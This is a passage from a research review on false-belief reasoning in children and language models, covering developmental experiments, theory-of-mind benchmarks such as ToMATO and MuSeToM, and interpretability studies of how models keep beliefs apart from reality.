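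Schidelko and Rakoczy tested 165 children aged four to seven over video calls, and their main analysis covers the 117 who first passed a standard false-belief item. Each child then saw two stories in which a cat watched a flower move from one box to another. The stories varied in two ways. In half of the versions, the cat left after the move and came back, the narrator didn't remind the child that the cat had seen the move, and the question was where the cat would look *first*. These changes should encourage children to reason from who saw what. Half of the versions also included a cow that had missed the move, which made it sensible to ask what the cat would do. In those versions, the children answered a question about each animal.

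In the version with the cat's departure and no cow, the children got only about 20% of the true-belief questions right. In the other three versions, they did better than chance. Removing the departure and adding the cow each helped, which fits both explanations to some degree.

The version with both the departure and the cow separates them best. A child who reasons only from who saw what should expect both animals to make a mistake, and so answer correctly about the cow and incorrectly about the cat. But the children did better than chance on both questions. Their answers about the two animals were also positively correlated (0.62 in the first story and 0.44 in the second), whereas reasoning only from who saw what would produce a negative correlation.

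Fabricius, who defends the first explanation, replied in 2026 that older children produced this result. In his reanalysis, children of about seven and a half got 90% of the true-belief questions right in that version, while those of about four and a half got 55%, no better than chance. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026) answer that he included children who had failed the first false-belief item, although the puzzle concerns only those who pass it. Among the children who had passed, every age group scored at least 75%.

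That is a fair answer, but the sample is small. The 117 children were split across four versions and four age groups, which leaves about seven per group. Rakoczy and Schidelko also acknowledge that their preregistration did not make this version's role clear, so its analysis counts as exploratory. They now consider a middle position possible, in which children can attribute beliefs from about age four but sometimes fall back on the simpler rule.

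The dispute matters for benchmarks because a wrong answer to a true-belief item can have more than one cause. Language models might also have learned from text that a question about what someone thinks usually means that person is mistaken. Putting a mistaken character and a well-informed one in the same story makes the question less odd. If the well-informed character leaves and returns, reasoning only from who saw what will give a wrong answer about her.

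### How a network keeps belief and reality apart

WBA's errors suggest that people need some way to keep their own knowledge from overriding their answers about someone else's belief. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han looked for an equivalent in language models. They used short texts that state both a belief and the truth, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". The order of the two statements varied at random, so always repeating the last colour would not work.

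The main experiments used open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from three families, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions, and they needed a few worked examples first. The researchers searched each model's internal activity for small components that control the answer. To test a component, they ran the model on two texts, copied the component from one run into the other and left everything else unchanged. If the answer changed, the component had some control over it.

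One component carries information about the colour. Copying it from a text with a different colour changed the model's answer about Anna's belief. It affected answers about reality almost as much, with components found using one kind of question keeping 87–95% of their effect on the other. This component therefore doesn't determine whether the model answers with the believed colour or the real one.

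That choice depends on other components, at the end of the unfinished sentence. The researchers took one from a text about someone's belief concerning a different object in a third colour, and inserted it where the model would otherwise have given the cup's real colour. The model then always gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be and never the third colour, so the component did not carry a colour itself. A component from a text about reality always had the reverse effect. Belief and reality have separate components of this kind, and substituting one for the other produced at most 28% of the effect.

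However, copying activity between texts could produce behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally use. To check this, the researchers removed each switch during ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief switch cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality switch cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing a random component of the same size, or the switch for the other question type, made almost no difference. So the model normally relies on these switches.

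The experiments are narrow. The text supplies both colours, so a model only has to select one, not predict what Anna will do. The experiments also use few templates, and one secondary control failed in the Qwen models, where inserting the belief switch partly disrupted the answer when the model was already going to report the belief. The mechanism also doesn't seem to be specific to belief. A companion paper by the same team reports a shared switching mechanism for fictional and counterfactual statements, which fits the overlap that Sahin and colleagues found between beliefs and outdated photographs.

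Smaller models show something like WBA's pattern. After four worked examples, a model with 3 billion parameters was 87% accurate at inferring what colour a character would think a cup was from which of two painters she had seen. When the text instead stated a belief and a conflicting truth, worked examples made the model's answers about the belief worse and made them depend on the order of the statements. The comparison is loose, because the text about the painters also mentions two colours, but it also suggests that inferring a belief and keeping it separate from a known fact are different demands. The larger models also default to reality. When given just "The cup is" to complete, they gave the real colour in 75–100% of cases.

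### False beliefs about feelings, desires and intentions

A belief can also be false about someone's state of mind, as when Bob thinks Alice is relieved but she is frustrated. *ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built around such cases. Two copies of Llama-3-70B-Instruct played characters in a conversation. Before each remark, one character wrote a thought about itself ("I feel…") and the other wrote a thought about its partner ("I think that she feels…"). Neither could see the other's thoughts, goals or personality description.

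These thoughts supply the reference labels for 5,400 multiple-choice questions about beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. A question went into the false-belief set if GPT-4o mini and at least two of three human annotators agreed that one character had at least partly misread the other. The set has 806 questions, all second-order. The table compares percentage scores on all second-order questions with those on the false-belief set. Guessing would give 25%.

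| Bob's belief is about Alice's… | GPT-4o mini: all | GPT-4o mini: false | People: all | People: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 65.2 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| Intentions | 64.9 | 47.4 | 93.8 | 78.1 |
| Desires | 75.7 | 71.8 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| Emotions | 71.9 | 72.0 | 81.2 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge | 69.6 | 58.6 | 87.5 | 93.8 |

The effect of falsity depends heavily on the kind of mental state. GPT-4o mini lost 17.5 points on intentions and 11 on knowledge but nothing on emotions, where it matched people. People also lost almost 16 points on intentions, so those questions may be harder. People did better on false beliefs about knowledge than on second-order questions about knowledge in general, but each human score is based on only 32 questions, so one answer changes it by about three points. All nine models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may do much better.

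It is less clear that the lower scores come from a failure to set aside the truth. The model is given only the conversation, without the thoughts, so it has to infer Alice's real feelings as well as Bob's idea of them. In this respect the questions resemble the unknown-truth videos more than the classic task. The wrong options are thoughts that the same character had at other points in the conversation, so a model that chooses one has not necessarily answered with Alice's real feelings.

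Some of the false beliefs may also be accidents of the role play. When Shinoda and colleagues let each character see the other's thoughts and instructions, annotators still judged that one had misread the other in 30.5% of a sample. Hiding both raised the share to 51.0%. If a character misreads a thought it can see, a reader may be unable to predict the mistake from the conversation.

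## Whether the belief is out of date

A false belief may once have been true, or it may have been wrong from the start. A belief is outdated if it was true earlier and the holder did not update it when the world changed. In the classic story, Alice's belief is both outdated and false, but a belief can be one without the other.

| What happens | Alice thinks the ball is in the… | It is in the… | Outdated | False |
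|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob moves the ball from the box to the basket while Alice is out | box | basket | Yes | Yes |
| Bob moves it while she is out, then puts it back | box | box | Yes | No |
| The ball was always in the basket, but Bob tells Alice it is in the box | box | basket | No | Yes |
| Alice watches Bob move the ball from the box to the basket | basket | basket | No | No |

If Bob moves the ball and then puts it back, Alice has missed two changes, and her belief is right only because they cancelled out. Calling her belief outdated is partly a choice of words. We could instead require an outdated belief to be wrong now, but then "outdated" would describe only a subset of false beliefs.

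The lie is especially useful in a test because the ball has never been in the box, where Alice thinks it is. Respondents who always name the ball's first location therefore get it wrong, as do those who always name its latest one. Classic templates contain only the move Alice doesn't see and, as a control, the move she watches. Ackerman's game also includes objects that someone puts back, and the OmniToM benchmark has a separate label, Temporal, for whether a belief is out of date.

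### Old beliefs and lies

The classic story may be hard for young children because they have to treat as false something that was true a moment ago. *On the Preschooler's Problem with the False Belief Task* (Zaitchik-Samet, 1989) tested this idea by comparing outdated beliefs with lies. In the standard version, Frog sees Big Bird's toy airplane in a toybox and goes home for lunch, and Big Bird then hides the airplane in the closet. In the other two versions, the airplane stays in the toybox. Big Bird tells the child he is going to make something up, then tells Frog that the airplane is in the closet. The child sees the airplane in the toybox in one of these versions and is only told it is there in the other.

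Each version went to 16 three-year-olds and 16 four-year-olds. These are the percentages of correct answers about what Frog thinks.

| Version | Age 3 | Age 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Frog's belief was once true | 44 | 94 |
| Big Bird lies, and the child has seen the airplane | 44 | 75 |
| Big Bird lies, and the child has only heard where it is | 72 | 84 |

The three-year-olds did no better when the belief had never been true than when it was outdated. They did better when they had not seen the truth, which fits the evidence that knowing the truth interferes with answers about someone else's belief. Some children were evidently unsure of what they had only heard. Several asked to look inside the toybox, and one whispered, "is it really in there?"

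With so few children in each group, a moderate effect of outdatedness could have gone unnoticed. The lie also meant that Frog heard about the airplane instead of seeing it. This difference could have hidden an advantage for beliefs that were never true, but only if hearsay made the question harder by about the same amount.

### Photographs and signposts

The same thesis contains the photograph experiments that Zaitchik published in 1990. The children first practised with a Polaroid camera. In one puppet show, Bert put a rubber duck on a bed and photographed it, and Ernie then moved it to a bathtub. The experimenter held up the photograph with its back to the child and asked where the duck was in the picture. Three-year-olds were right 46% of the time, compared with 54% on similar stories about beliefs. Four-year-olds were right 67% of the time on photographs and 89% on beliefs.

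Forgetting doesn't explain the errors. In a second experiment, 26 four-year-olds correctly said where the duck was now and where it had been when Bert took the picture, but they got only 72% of the questions about the picture right. Zaitchik also tested whether children lose track when a device acts on one object and not on another. In her cardboard tube, pulling out a rod dropped one toy to the bottom while a second toy stayed at the top. Three-year-olds located the toys correctly 70% of the time (chance was 25%), but the same children got only 25% of the photograph questions right (chance was 50%). Zaitchik concluded that young children's problem extends beyond minds to other representations that conflict with reality.

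If one problem caused both failures, the children who failed one task should usually have failed the other. Perner, Leekam and colleagues gave both tasks to 66 three- and four-year-olds and found almost no such connection (*Misrepresentation and Referential Confusion*, unpublished manuscript). Overall success was similar, at 56% for beliefs and 45% for photographs, but 21 children passed both tasks, 17 failed both, and 28 passed only one. The correlation between the tasks was 0.15.

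Telling children where to look also helped them more with photographs than with beliefs. In another experiment with 36 children, correct answers about a photograph rose from about 35% to 67% when the experimenter made the child look at the back of it while answering. Making the child look at the doll with the false belief raised correct answers only from 28% to 33%. The belief scores were low partly because half the children heard the strange question "In Mary's head, what is on Peter's shirt?" Among the 18 who heard the usual wording, the instruction still helped more with photographs. Perner and colleagues think that a question about a shirt "in the photo" leaves young children unsure whether it means the shirt in the photograph or the one in front of them. Looking at the photograph removes this doubt. The improvement would be hard to explain if children thought that photographs change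 with the scene, as a mirror image does.

Perner and colleagues also tested copies that are not pictures of the original. A doll called Curly had a bicycle printed on his shirt, and his friend Blondy got the same print on his own. The experimenter then washed Curly's shirt and printed a butterfly on it. The 17 children, mostly about three years old and from a highly selective nursery, knew what was on Blondy's shirt 94% of the time, so they understood that a copy can stay the same when the original changes. They were right only 53% of the time when they had to say what was on Curly's shirt in a drawing made before the change.

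Perner and Leekam (2008), in *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, argue that the photograph task and the false-belief task differ in structure. A photograph of the duck on the bed is out of date once the duck is in the bathtub, but it still accurately shows the earlier scene. A signpost that still points to the bed misrepresents the present, as a false belief does, because people use it to find out where the duck is now. Perner and Leekam report that children's performance on a false-sign task is strongly associated with their performance on the false-belief task, and that autistic children have severe problems with misleading signals.

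Autistic children pass the photograph task, but this is limited evidence that their difficulty is specific to beliefs, because an old photograph doesn't misrepresent the present. They may have difficulty with anything that does. Iao and Leekam (2014), in *Nonspecificity and theory of mind*, also argue against a mechanism specific to beliefs, using a false-sign task that needs no language.

### Adults' response times

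If people have a mechanism specialised for beliefs, adults might answer questions about a false belief faster than questions about an outdated photograph. *Evidence for a Weak but Reliable Processing Advantage for False Beliefs* (Samuel, Cole and colleagues, 2023) tested this by measuring response times in four experiments with 136 adults. In each video, a woman put a gift in one of two drawers, photographed it and left. A man then took the gift out and either put it back or moved it to the other drawer. An icon told the participant whether to indicate where the woman thought the gift was, where the photograph would show it, or where it really was.

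| Question about | Gift put back | Gift moved |
|---|---|---|
| The woman's belief | 936 | 1,035 |
| The photograph | 931 | 1,098 |

When the gift had moved, people answered questions about the belief 63 milliseconds faster. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and statistically significant in only two of the four experiments. Samuel and colleagues accept that people may simply have more practice thinking about beliefs.

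The comparison also changes two things at once, because a false belief misrepresents the present and an old photograph does not. Samuel and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the slower answers about photographs. They think a false belief conflicts with what the participant knows, which should take time to overcome, while an outdated photograph creates no such conflict. The times in the table don't fit this view neatly, because answers were also slower when the photograph was outdated. Moving the gift added 99 milliseconds to answers about the belief and 167 to answers about the photograph.

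A reviewer of the study pointed out that the woman took the photograph to send to a friend. If she meant it to show the friend where the gift was, it arguably became false once the man moved the gift. So whether a picture counts as false or only out of date depends partly on what people use it for.

### Old and current values in a language model

Sahin and colleagues wrote stories from three templates to compare beliefs with photographs and computer code. The templates are about a food truck that moves, a woman who dyes her hair and a library book that a librarian reshelves. In one story, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. In the true-belief version, Alice sees Bob move it. In the photograph versions, someone photographs the truck before or after the move.

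The code versions use a Python list called *a*. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name (an alias). If the program then changes an element of *a* from R to S, the copy still contains R, but the alias gives S. The copy corresponds to Blondy's shirt, which keeps the bicycle when Curly's shirt changes.

Sahin and colleagues call a belief, photograph or copied list "diverged" if it keeps its original content after the world or the original list has changed. They wrote matched pairs of prompts that differed in whether the belief, photograph or copy had diverged, in the correct answer, or in both.

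| What differs | One prompt | The other prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Juniper to Elm, Alice sees the move | Elm and Elm |
| Answer | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses the move | Elm and Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses the move | Elm to Juniper, Alice sees the move | Elm and Juniper |

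They then ran the model on both prompts in a pair. At the last token of the second prompt, they replaced the output of one attention head with the output of the same head from the first prompt. The effect of this swap is

*s* = *m*(after the swap) − *m*(before the swap)

where *m* is the model's score for the answer that the swap should favour, minus its score for the second prompt's correct answer. These scores, called logits, are the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities for the next token.

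The pairs that differ only in divergence are the most informative. Both correct answers are "Elm", so copying a head that carries only the answer should change nothing. Copying a head that carries the information that Alice's belief is out of date should push the answer to the second prompt towards "Juniper", where the truck was at first. "Juniper" is not the correct answer to either prompt, so a head with this effect must carry something other than the answer.

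Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct has 1,920 heads in 48 layers, and the researchers repeated the swap for every one. The heads that mattered most for divergence were in layers 29–35, and those that mattered most for the answer were in layers 36–46. Across heads, the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.21. When both properties changed, the effect of swapping a head was close to the sum of its effects in the two simpler comparisons. Across all heads, the sums correlated with these joint effects at 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence effects alone and 0.72 for the answer effects alone. In Gemma-2-27B-it, the sums correlated with the joint effects at 0.99.

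Largely the same heads responded to divergence in beliefs, photographs and code, and the researchers could shift Qwen's answers by changing the outputs of 22 of them. They calculated the average difference in these outputs between diverged and non-diverged prompts of one kind, such as photographs, and used it to push Qwen towards the opposite answer on a prompt of the same or another kind. They compared each change with a random one of the same size.

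The signals derived from beliefs, photographs and code overlap heavily but are not fully interchangeable. On belief prompts, the photograph-derived difference moved the scores by 23.2 logits, the belief-derived difference by 20.9 and the code-derived difference by 15.6. The belief-derived difference transferred less well to the other prompts. It had 68% of the effect of the photograph-derived difference on photograph prompts and 36% of the effect of the code-derived difference on code prompts.

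Sahin and colleagues propose that the divergence signal is a pointer that determines whether the later heads look up the old or the current value. Prakash and colleagues described a related mechanism, called a lookback, in belief stories. To test the proposal, Sahin and colleagues added or removed the average difference between false-belief and true-belief prompts just before the later heads. Removing it from false-belief prompts shifted those heads' attention from the old location to the current one, and adding it to true-belief prompts did the reverse. The model's answers changed less than its attention did. Adding the difference made the model name the old location in 31% of true-belief prompts, but removing it made the model name the current location in only 5% of false-belief prompts. The pointer is therefore probably only part of the mechanism.

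### Is the signal about falsity?

In the belief stories, every diverged belief is both outdated and false, and every other belief is neither. None of the stories includes a lie or an object that someone puts back, so they cannot show which property the divergence heads respond to. The other materials suggest that the heads respond to outdatedness. If Perner and Leekam are right, neither an old photograph nor a copied list that keeps its original values misrepresents anything. But both, like Alice's belief, keep an old value after a change.

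One of the code experiments resembles the story in which Bob puts the ball back. Suppose a program copies a list and then changes only the first element of the original. The copy as a whole is out of date, but its second element still matches the original. Sahin and colleagues asked about both changed and unchanged elements, and compared the heads' outputs across 144 programs. Similarity between the outputs correlated with whether the question was about the copy (0.28, controlling for whether the element differed between the copy and the original), but hardly at all with whether the element differed (0.02, controlling for whether the question was about the copy).

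This is only weak evidence, because the correlations are low and the outputs were more closely related to the element's position in the original list (0.41). The original list also changed in every program, so the heads may have distinguished copies from aliases without detecting that the copies were out of date.

Word order could also explain the story results. The stories always mention the old location first, so a signal meaning "choose the first place mentioned" would look the same as one meaning "this belief is out of date". In code, the researchers could vary position separately. When they matched the correct answer's position between prompts, swapping the divergence heads still had 89–99% of its usual effect. They did not run an equivalent test on the stories, but the passages by Trott and colleagues could provide one because they vary which location comes first.

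Sahin and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used three story templates and two models, and ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. All the beliefs were first order, and each story contained a single change. They suggest testing a character who sees an object move and later hears, wrongly, that it is still in its old place. Her false belief would match an earlier state of the world, but it wouldn't be outdated in the sense used here, because she updated it and was then misled.

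### When new evidence is too weak

In the classic story, Alice's belief is out of date because she never learns of the move. People also keep old beliefs when new evidence is too weak to overturn them. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell when another person should revise a belief. In one example, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. According to the benchmark, she should now believe it contains almond milk if she tastes the foam and finds it light, airy and almond-like, but she should keep her earlier belief if she only sees a carton of almond milk nearby.

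Chan and colleagues built 2,415 items from 220 stories in two older benchmarks, BigToM and OpenToM. Language models wrote the cues in each item, which describe sights, sounds, smells, tastes, touch and awareness of the body's position. Three people checked each cue and labelled it sufficient, relevant but insufficient, or irrelevant. One task is to decide whether the person in the story should change their mind, and another is to decide what that person should believe afterwards. The figures are percentages of correct answers on single-cue items, without step-by-step prompting.

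| Model | Should the belief change? | What is the belief now? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.2 | 50.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 82.5 | 61.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 67.4 | 75.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| Three graduate students | 94.3 | 93.8 |

Of the models, MiniMax-M2.5 scored highest on the yes-or-no task and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored highest on the other task. The only closed models in the study were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the scores are weak evidence about current frontier models.

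The models were much better at accepting sufficient evidence than at rejecting relevant but insufficient evidence. The gap was 46 percentage points for MiniMax-M2.5 and 69 for GPT-4o. Chan and colleagues also compared pairs of cues within the same story, one sufficient and one relevant but insufficient. Models judged both cues correctly in only 26.7% of these pairs, compared with 47.4% when the second cue was irrelevant. So the models often treated any relevant cue as enough, though they did not simply answer "yes" to everything.

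When models had to choose what a person believed after an insufficient cue, they chose the new belief in 49.4% of answers and uncertainty in 25.9%. The benchmark counts both as wrong, but uncertainty is often a reasonable answer. Someone who sees an almond-milk carton beside her cup might well begin to doubt what she believed, and Chan and colleagues say that a "no change" label allows for reduced confidence. The answers that chose the new belief are much stronger evidence that models too readily assume people have changed their minds. Some of the scores may also reflect clues in the wording of the generated cues, because a classifier that saw only the cue did better than chance.

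A model that revises a character's belief too readily could also make errors on classic items. If Alice comes back and notices that the basket's lid is slightly open, the model might decide this is enough for her to conclude that the ball has moved there. It would then give the same answer, "basket", as a model that ignored her belief and named the ball's real location. The classic stories usually contain no such ambiguous evidence, so they don't test for this error.

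### One general skill or two steps?

Sahin and colleagues' results are the best evidence that answering these questions takes at least two steps: working out whether the old or the current value applies, and retrieving that value. Different heads contribute most to each step, and their effects add up. Both steps are general, because similar heads are involved for beliefs, photographs and code. In these two models, at least, the "one general skill" and "two steps" explanations are therefore compatible.

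MuSeToM seems to show a similar division, because most models did better at deciding whether a belief should change than at choosing the new belief. But guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and less often on a question with more options, which could account for some of the gap. Kimi-K2-Thinking also showed the reverse pattern. The scores therefore don't establish that these are two separate steps, but they show more clearly that models have trouble judging how much evidence is enough, a judgment that the stories in Sahin and colleagues' experiments never required.

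Research with children is a reason not to equate retrieving an old value with understanding false belief. Children who knew that Blondy's shirt would keep its bicycle could handle an old copy, yet many children of about that age fail the false-belief task. Perner and colleagues also found that passing the photograph task was a weak predictor of passing the belief task. A language model might likewise retrieve old values reliably and still fail when a belief was never true.

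Adding the two missing stories to the head-swapping experiments would test this directly. If the divergence heads respond when Bob puts the ball back but not when he lies, they track changes that the belief's holder missed. If they respond when he lies but not when he puts the ball back, they track whether the belief conflicts with the world.

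## What information the holder had

Researchers use "access" for two different properties. One is the holder's access, which is whether Alice saw Bob move the ball, heard about it or could work it out. The other is the distribution of knowledge, which is whether the information is private to one character, shared by some or common to all.

Adding a third character, Carol, separates how many characters know about the move from whether Alice is wrong about it. If Carol watches Bob move the ball while Alice is out, two of the three characters know about the move, and Alice is wrong about where the ball is. If Alice watches while Carol is out, two of the three still know, but Alice is right. If both are out, the knowledge is private to Bob, and Alice has the same false belief as when Carol watched.

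A question about where Alice thinks the ball is depends only on her own access to information. Questions about the group, such as who could tell her where it is, depend on how access is distributed among the characters. Second-order questions depend on more than these two properties. When Alice secretly watches through the window, she and Bob both know about the move, but Bob doesn't know that she knows. A label like Knowledge Access in *OmniToM* (2026) could refer to one character's access or to its distribution across the group, so readers have to check its definition.

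### From the event to the action

For Bob's moving the ball to affect where Alice searches, she has to see the move or hear about it, take in what she saw or heard, form a belief about where the ball is now, and act on that belief. A model can go wrong at any of these steps.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two stories that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she reads the label. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 answered the original stories correctly, assigning probabilities of 99% to "chocolate" and 98% to "basket". Ullman's changes made those answers wrong, but the model still gave them.

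| Step | Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The cat sits *on* the basket, Mark moves it *onto* the box, and John looks around the room when he returns | John thinks it is on the basket (97%) |
| Hearing | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box, and John believes him | John thinks it is in the basket (97%) |
| Taking in | Sam looks at the label but cannot read | Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate (98%) |
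| Believing | Sam put the popcorn in the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate (87%) |

The step from belief to action can fail too, as it did for Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM.

The table sorts the stories by the step that Ullman changed, which may not be the step where the model went wrong. A model could give every wrong answer about the bag just by repeating the label. But Ullman found that the answers depended strongly on whether the character read the label at the end of the story.

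### Ignorance and error

If Sam cannot read, she has no reason to think the bag contains popcorn either, so she doesn't know what is in it. Alice, in the classic story, has a definite belief that is false.

The verb "know" does not separate false belief from ignorance. Bio and Khemlani explain in *Naïve epistemics* that the verb is factive, so "Olga knows that there's a queen in the deck" presupposes that there is one. "Alice doesn't know that the ball is in the basket" is therefore true whether she thinks it is in the box or has no idea where it is. A model could correctly deny that she knows and still be unable to predict where she will look.

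*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) illustrates the point with memo, a formal language for describing what people think. A candy box contains a pencil, and a friend who relies on the label has to guess what is inside. In memo, the command "thinks" gives the friend her own version of the contents, so the program predicts that she will guess candy. A reduced language, memo-junior, has "knows" but not "thinks". The closest program in memo-junior gives the friend the observer's information, so it would predict that she correctly guesses the pencil.

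Benchmarks often mix ignorance and error. *FANToM* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2023) includes both in its sample conversations. In one, Kailey goes for coffee while Linda tells the others that her dog is a golden retriever, and the correct answer is that Kailey does not know the breed. In another, Gina is away when Anna explains that she got through hard workouts by remembering why she wanted to get fit. Gina then hears Anna say that she likes energetic music when she exercises. According to the reference label, Gina believes that Anna motivated herself with music. Gina might well guess that, but she might also have no opinion.

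Items about ignorance are less demanding in one respect, because a model only has to infer that Kailey missed the information, while for Alice it also has to infer what she believed before the move.

### The transparent bag

Ullman's best-known change makes the bag transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability to her believing that the bag was full of chocolate. Its answers were unstable, however. When the story continued with Sam's delight at finding the bag and the model had to complete "She loves eating", it gave popcorn a 58% probability, but an accidental extra space in the prompt made chocolate the more likely answer.

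Shapira and colleagues tested a larger set of stories with transparent containers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time. Guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the models were consistently following the label.

To find out which inference was missing, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, 2024) added the possible missing inferences to the stories one at a time. In their example, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. It must infer that she can see through the container, that she looks at it, and that she recognises what she sees. If a model fails because it doesn't make one of these inferences, stating that inference in the text should help. Pi and colleagues used 14 stories and tested each model on each version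 20 times. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent, and Anna reads the label | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 18.6 | 20.0 |
| The text adds that anyone can see inside | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 32.9 | 36.1 |
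| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27.1 |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 55.7 |

Explaining that the container was see-through made no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. Adding that Anna looked at the container nearly doubled accuracy, but it was still below chance. Adding that she recognised the contents brought accuracy close to the 90% that Kosinski had reported for the unaltered stories. GPT-4 could therefore usually infer what Anna liked once told what she knew, but it did not reliably infer what she knew from what she could see.

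The last two versions are controls that Pi and colleagues added after seeing these results. The label control is almost identical in wording and length, so adding a sentence cannot by itself explain the jump. The visualising control also mentions Anna's mind, but it helped much less. Even so, "recognises what is inside" nearly gives the answer away. The experiment shows that GPT-4 failed somewhere before that point, but not that only one inference was missing. GPT-3.5 stayed close to chance, so it probably had other problems.

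Keller and Eisenmann take these results to mean that models lack knowledge of the world, not the ability to represent beliefs. On this view, a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, so it has trouble inferring what someone can see in one. The results only partly fit this explanation, because telling the models that anyone could see inside did not help. The models had to be told what Anna herself did and recognised, and Pi and colleagues say that inferring this is arguably part of theory of mind. They also note that people did relatively poorly on transparent-container stories in a study by Strachan and colleagues. Some of the difficulty may come from the stories, since mentioning that Anna reads the label suggests that the label matters.

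Newer models mostly get these items right. In January 2026, de Haan and colleagues reported testing models on two new stories for each of Ullman's changes, with marks for both the answer and the reasoning. Claude, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 got full marks on the transparent-container stories, which correspond to Sam's bag. Claude with its reasoning turned off got half marks. The reasoning models also got full marks when the character heard about the move from someone else.

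The models still did poorly on two variants of the cat story. When the containers were transparent, GPT-5 got half marks and the others got none. When the object was *on* the containers instead of *in* them, every model scored zero. De Haan and colleagues suspect that these variants are easy only for someone who can picture the scene.

Another possible explanation is that in these stories, unlike the one about the bag, the character misses an event but can see its result. John was at school when Mark moved the cat, but he can find it by looking around. A model that always gives the old location as the belief of anyone absent during a move would pass ordinary false-belief items and fail these. Two stories per change are too few to decide between the explanations. In either case, a record of who watched the move is not enough to label John's belief, because he can work out the move from what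 he sees.

### Who perceived what

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, scored perception and belief separately. They marked which characters perceived each sentence in stories from ToMi and each remark in conversations from FANToM. Eight models then had to list who perceived each sentence or remark. In a separate task, the models received the correct list and answered the usual belief questions.

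On average, the models named the right perceivers for 78.1% of the sentences in ToMi and 92.6% of the remarks in FANToM. Most models did this about equally well whether the character's belief was true or false. But even with the correct list of perceivers, they answered worse when the belief was false. Jung and colleagues then deleted everything the character had not perceived. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on ToMi.

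| Model | False belief, perceivers listed | False belief, unperceived text deleted | True belief, perceivers listed | True belief, unperceived text deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.3 | 99.3 | 98.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3 | 99.3 | 85.4 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 38.4 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 32.0 | 98.0 | 81.0 | 67.7 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.7 | 97.0 | 89.4 | 75.7 |

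The models had the correct information about perception in both versions, so the large gains on false beliefs are good evidence that they had trouble ignoring what the character didn't know. WBA, the stroke patient, had a similar problem. But deleting the move from the text also makes the question much easier, because a model can then answer by reporting where the text says the object is.

On true-belief questions, four of the five models did worse after the deletion, although it removes little from those stories. Jung and colleagues suspect that the wording of the questions is the cause. SymbolicToM, an earlier method that replaces "Where will Bob look for the celery?" with "Where is the celery?", did better on these items. Like the children who failed true-belief tasks, the models may have treated a question about where someone will look as a sign that the person was mistaken.

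It is less certain that these models were good at inferring perception, because an average over all sentences is a poor measure of how they did on the one sentence that describes the move. Qwen3.5-9B also showed the opposite pattern in Yin and colleagues' household task, though the access question there was broader.

Wang and Zang (2026), in *ABACUS*, separated the judgments about a story from the rule that combines them. A large model, Kimi K3, wrote short programs in advance. A much smaller one, Kev-4B, then supplied the judgments for each new story. In one story, Tanya sees a low tide before an earthquake raises the water. Kev-4B estimates what she believed at first, what the water is like now and whether she noticed the change. The program gives each possible answer *a* the score

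*s*(*a*) = (1 − *w*) *p*₀(*a*) + *w* *p*₁(*a*)

where *p*₀(*a*) is the probability that *a* was her first belief, *p*₁(*a*) is the probability that *a* is true now, and *w* is the probability that she noticed the change. When *w* is close to 0, the program predicts that she keeps her old belief. When *w* is close to 1, it predicts that she has the new one.

Programs of this kind raised Kev-4B's accuracy from 61.0% to 89.5% on belief questions from FANToM, but only from 57.5% to 71.1% on questions about whether the same people had a piece of information. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) reports that its method, RecToM, sometimes misjudged who could observe an event and sometimes reconstructed a character's perspective correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

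### Who knows the answer

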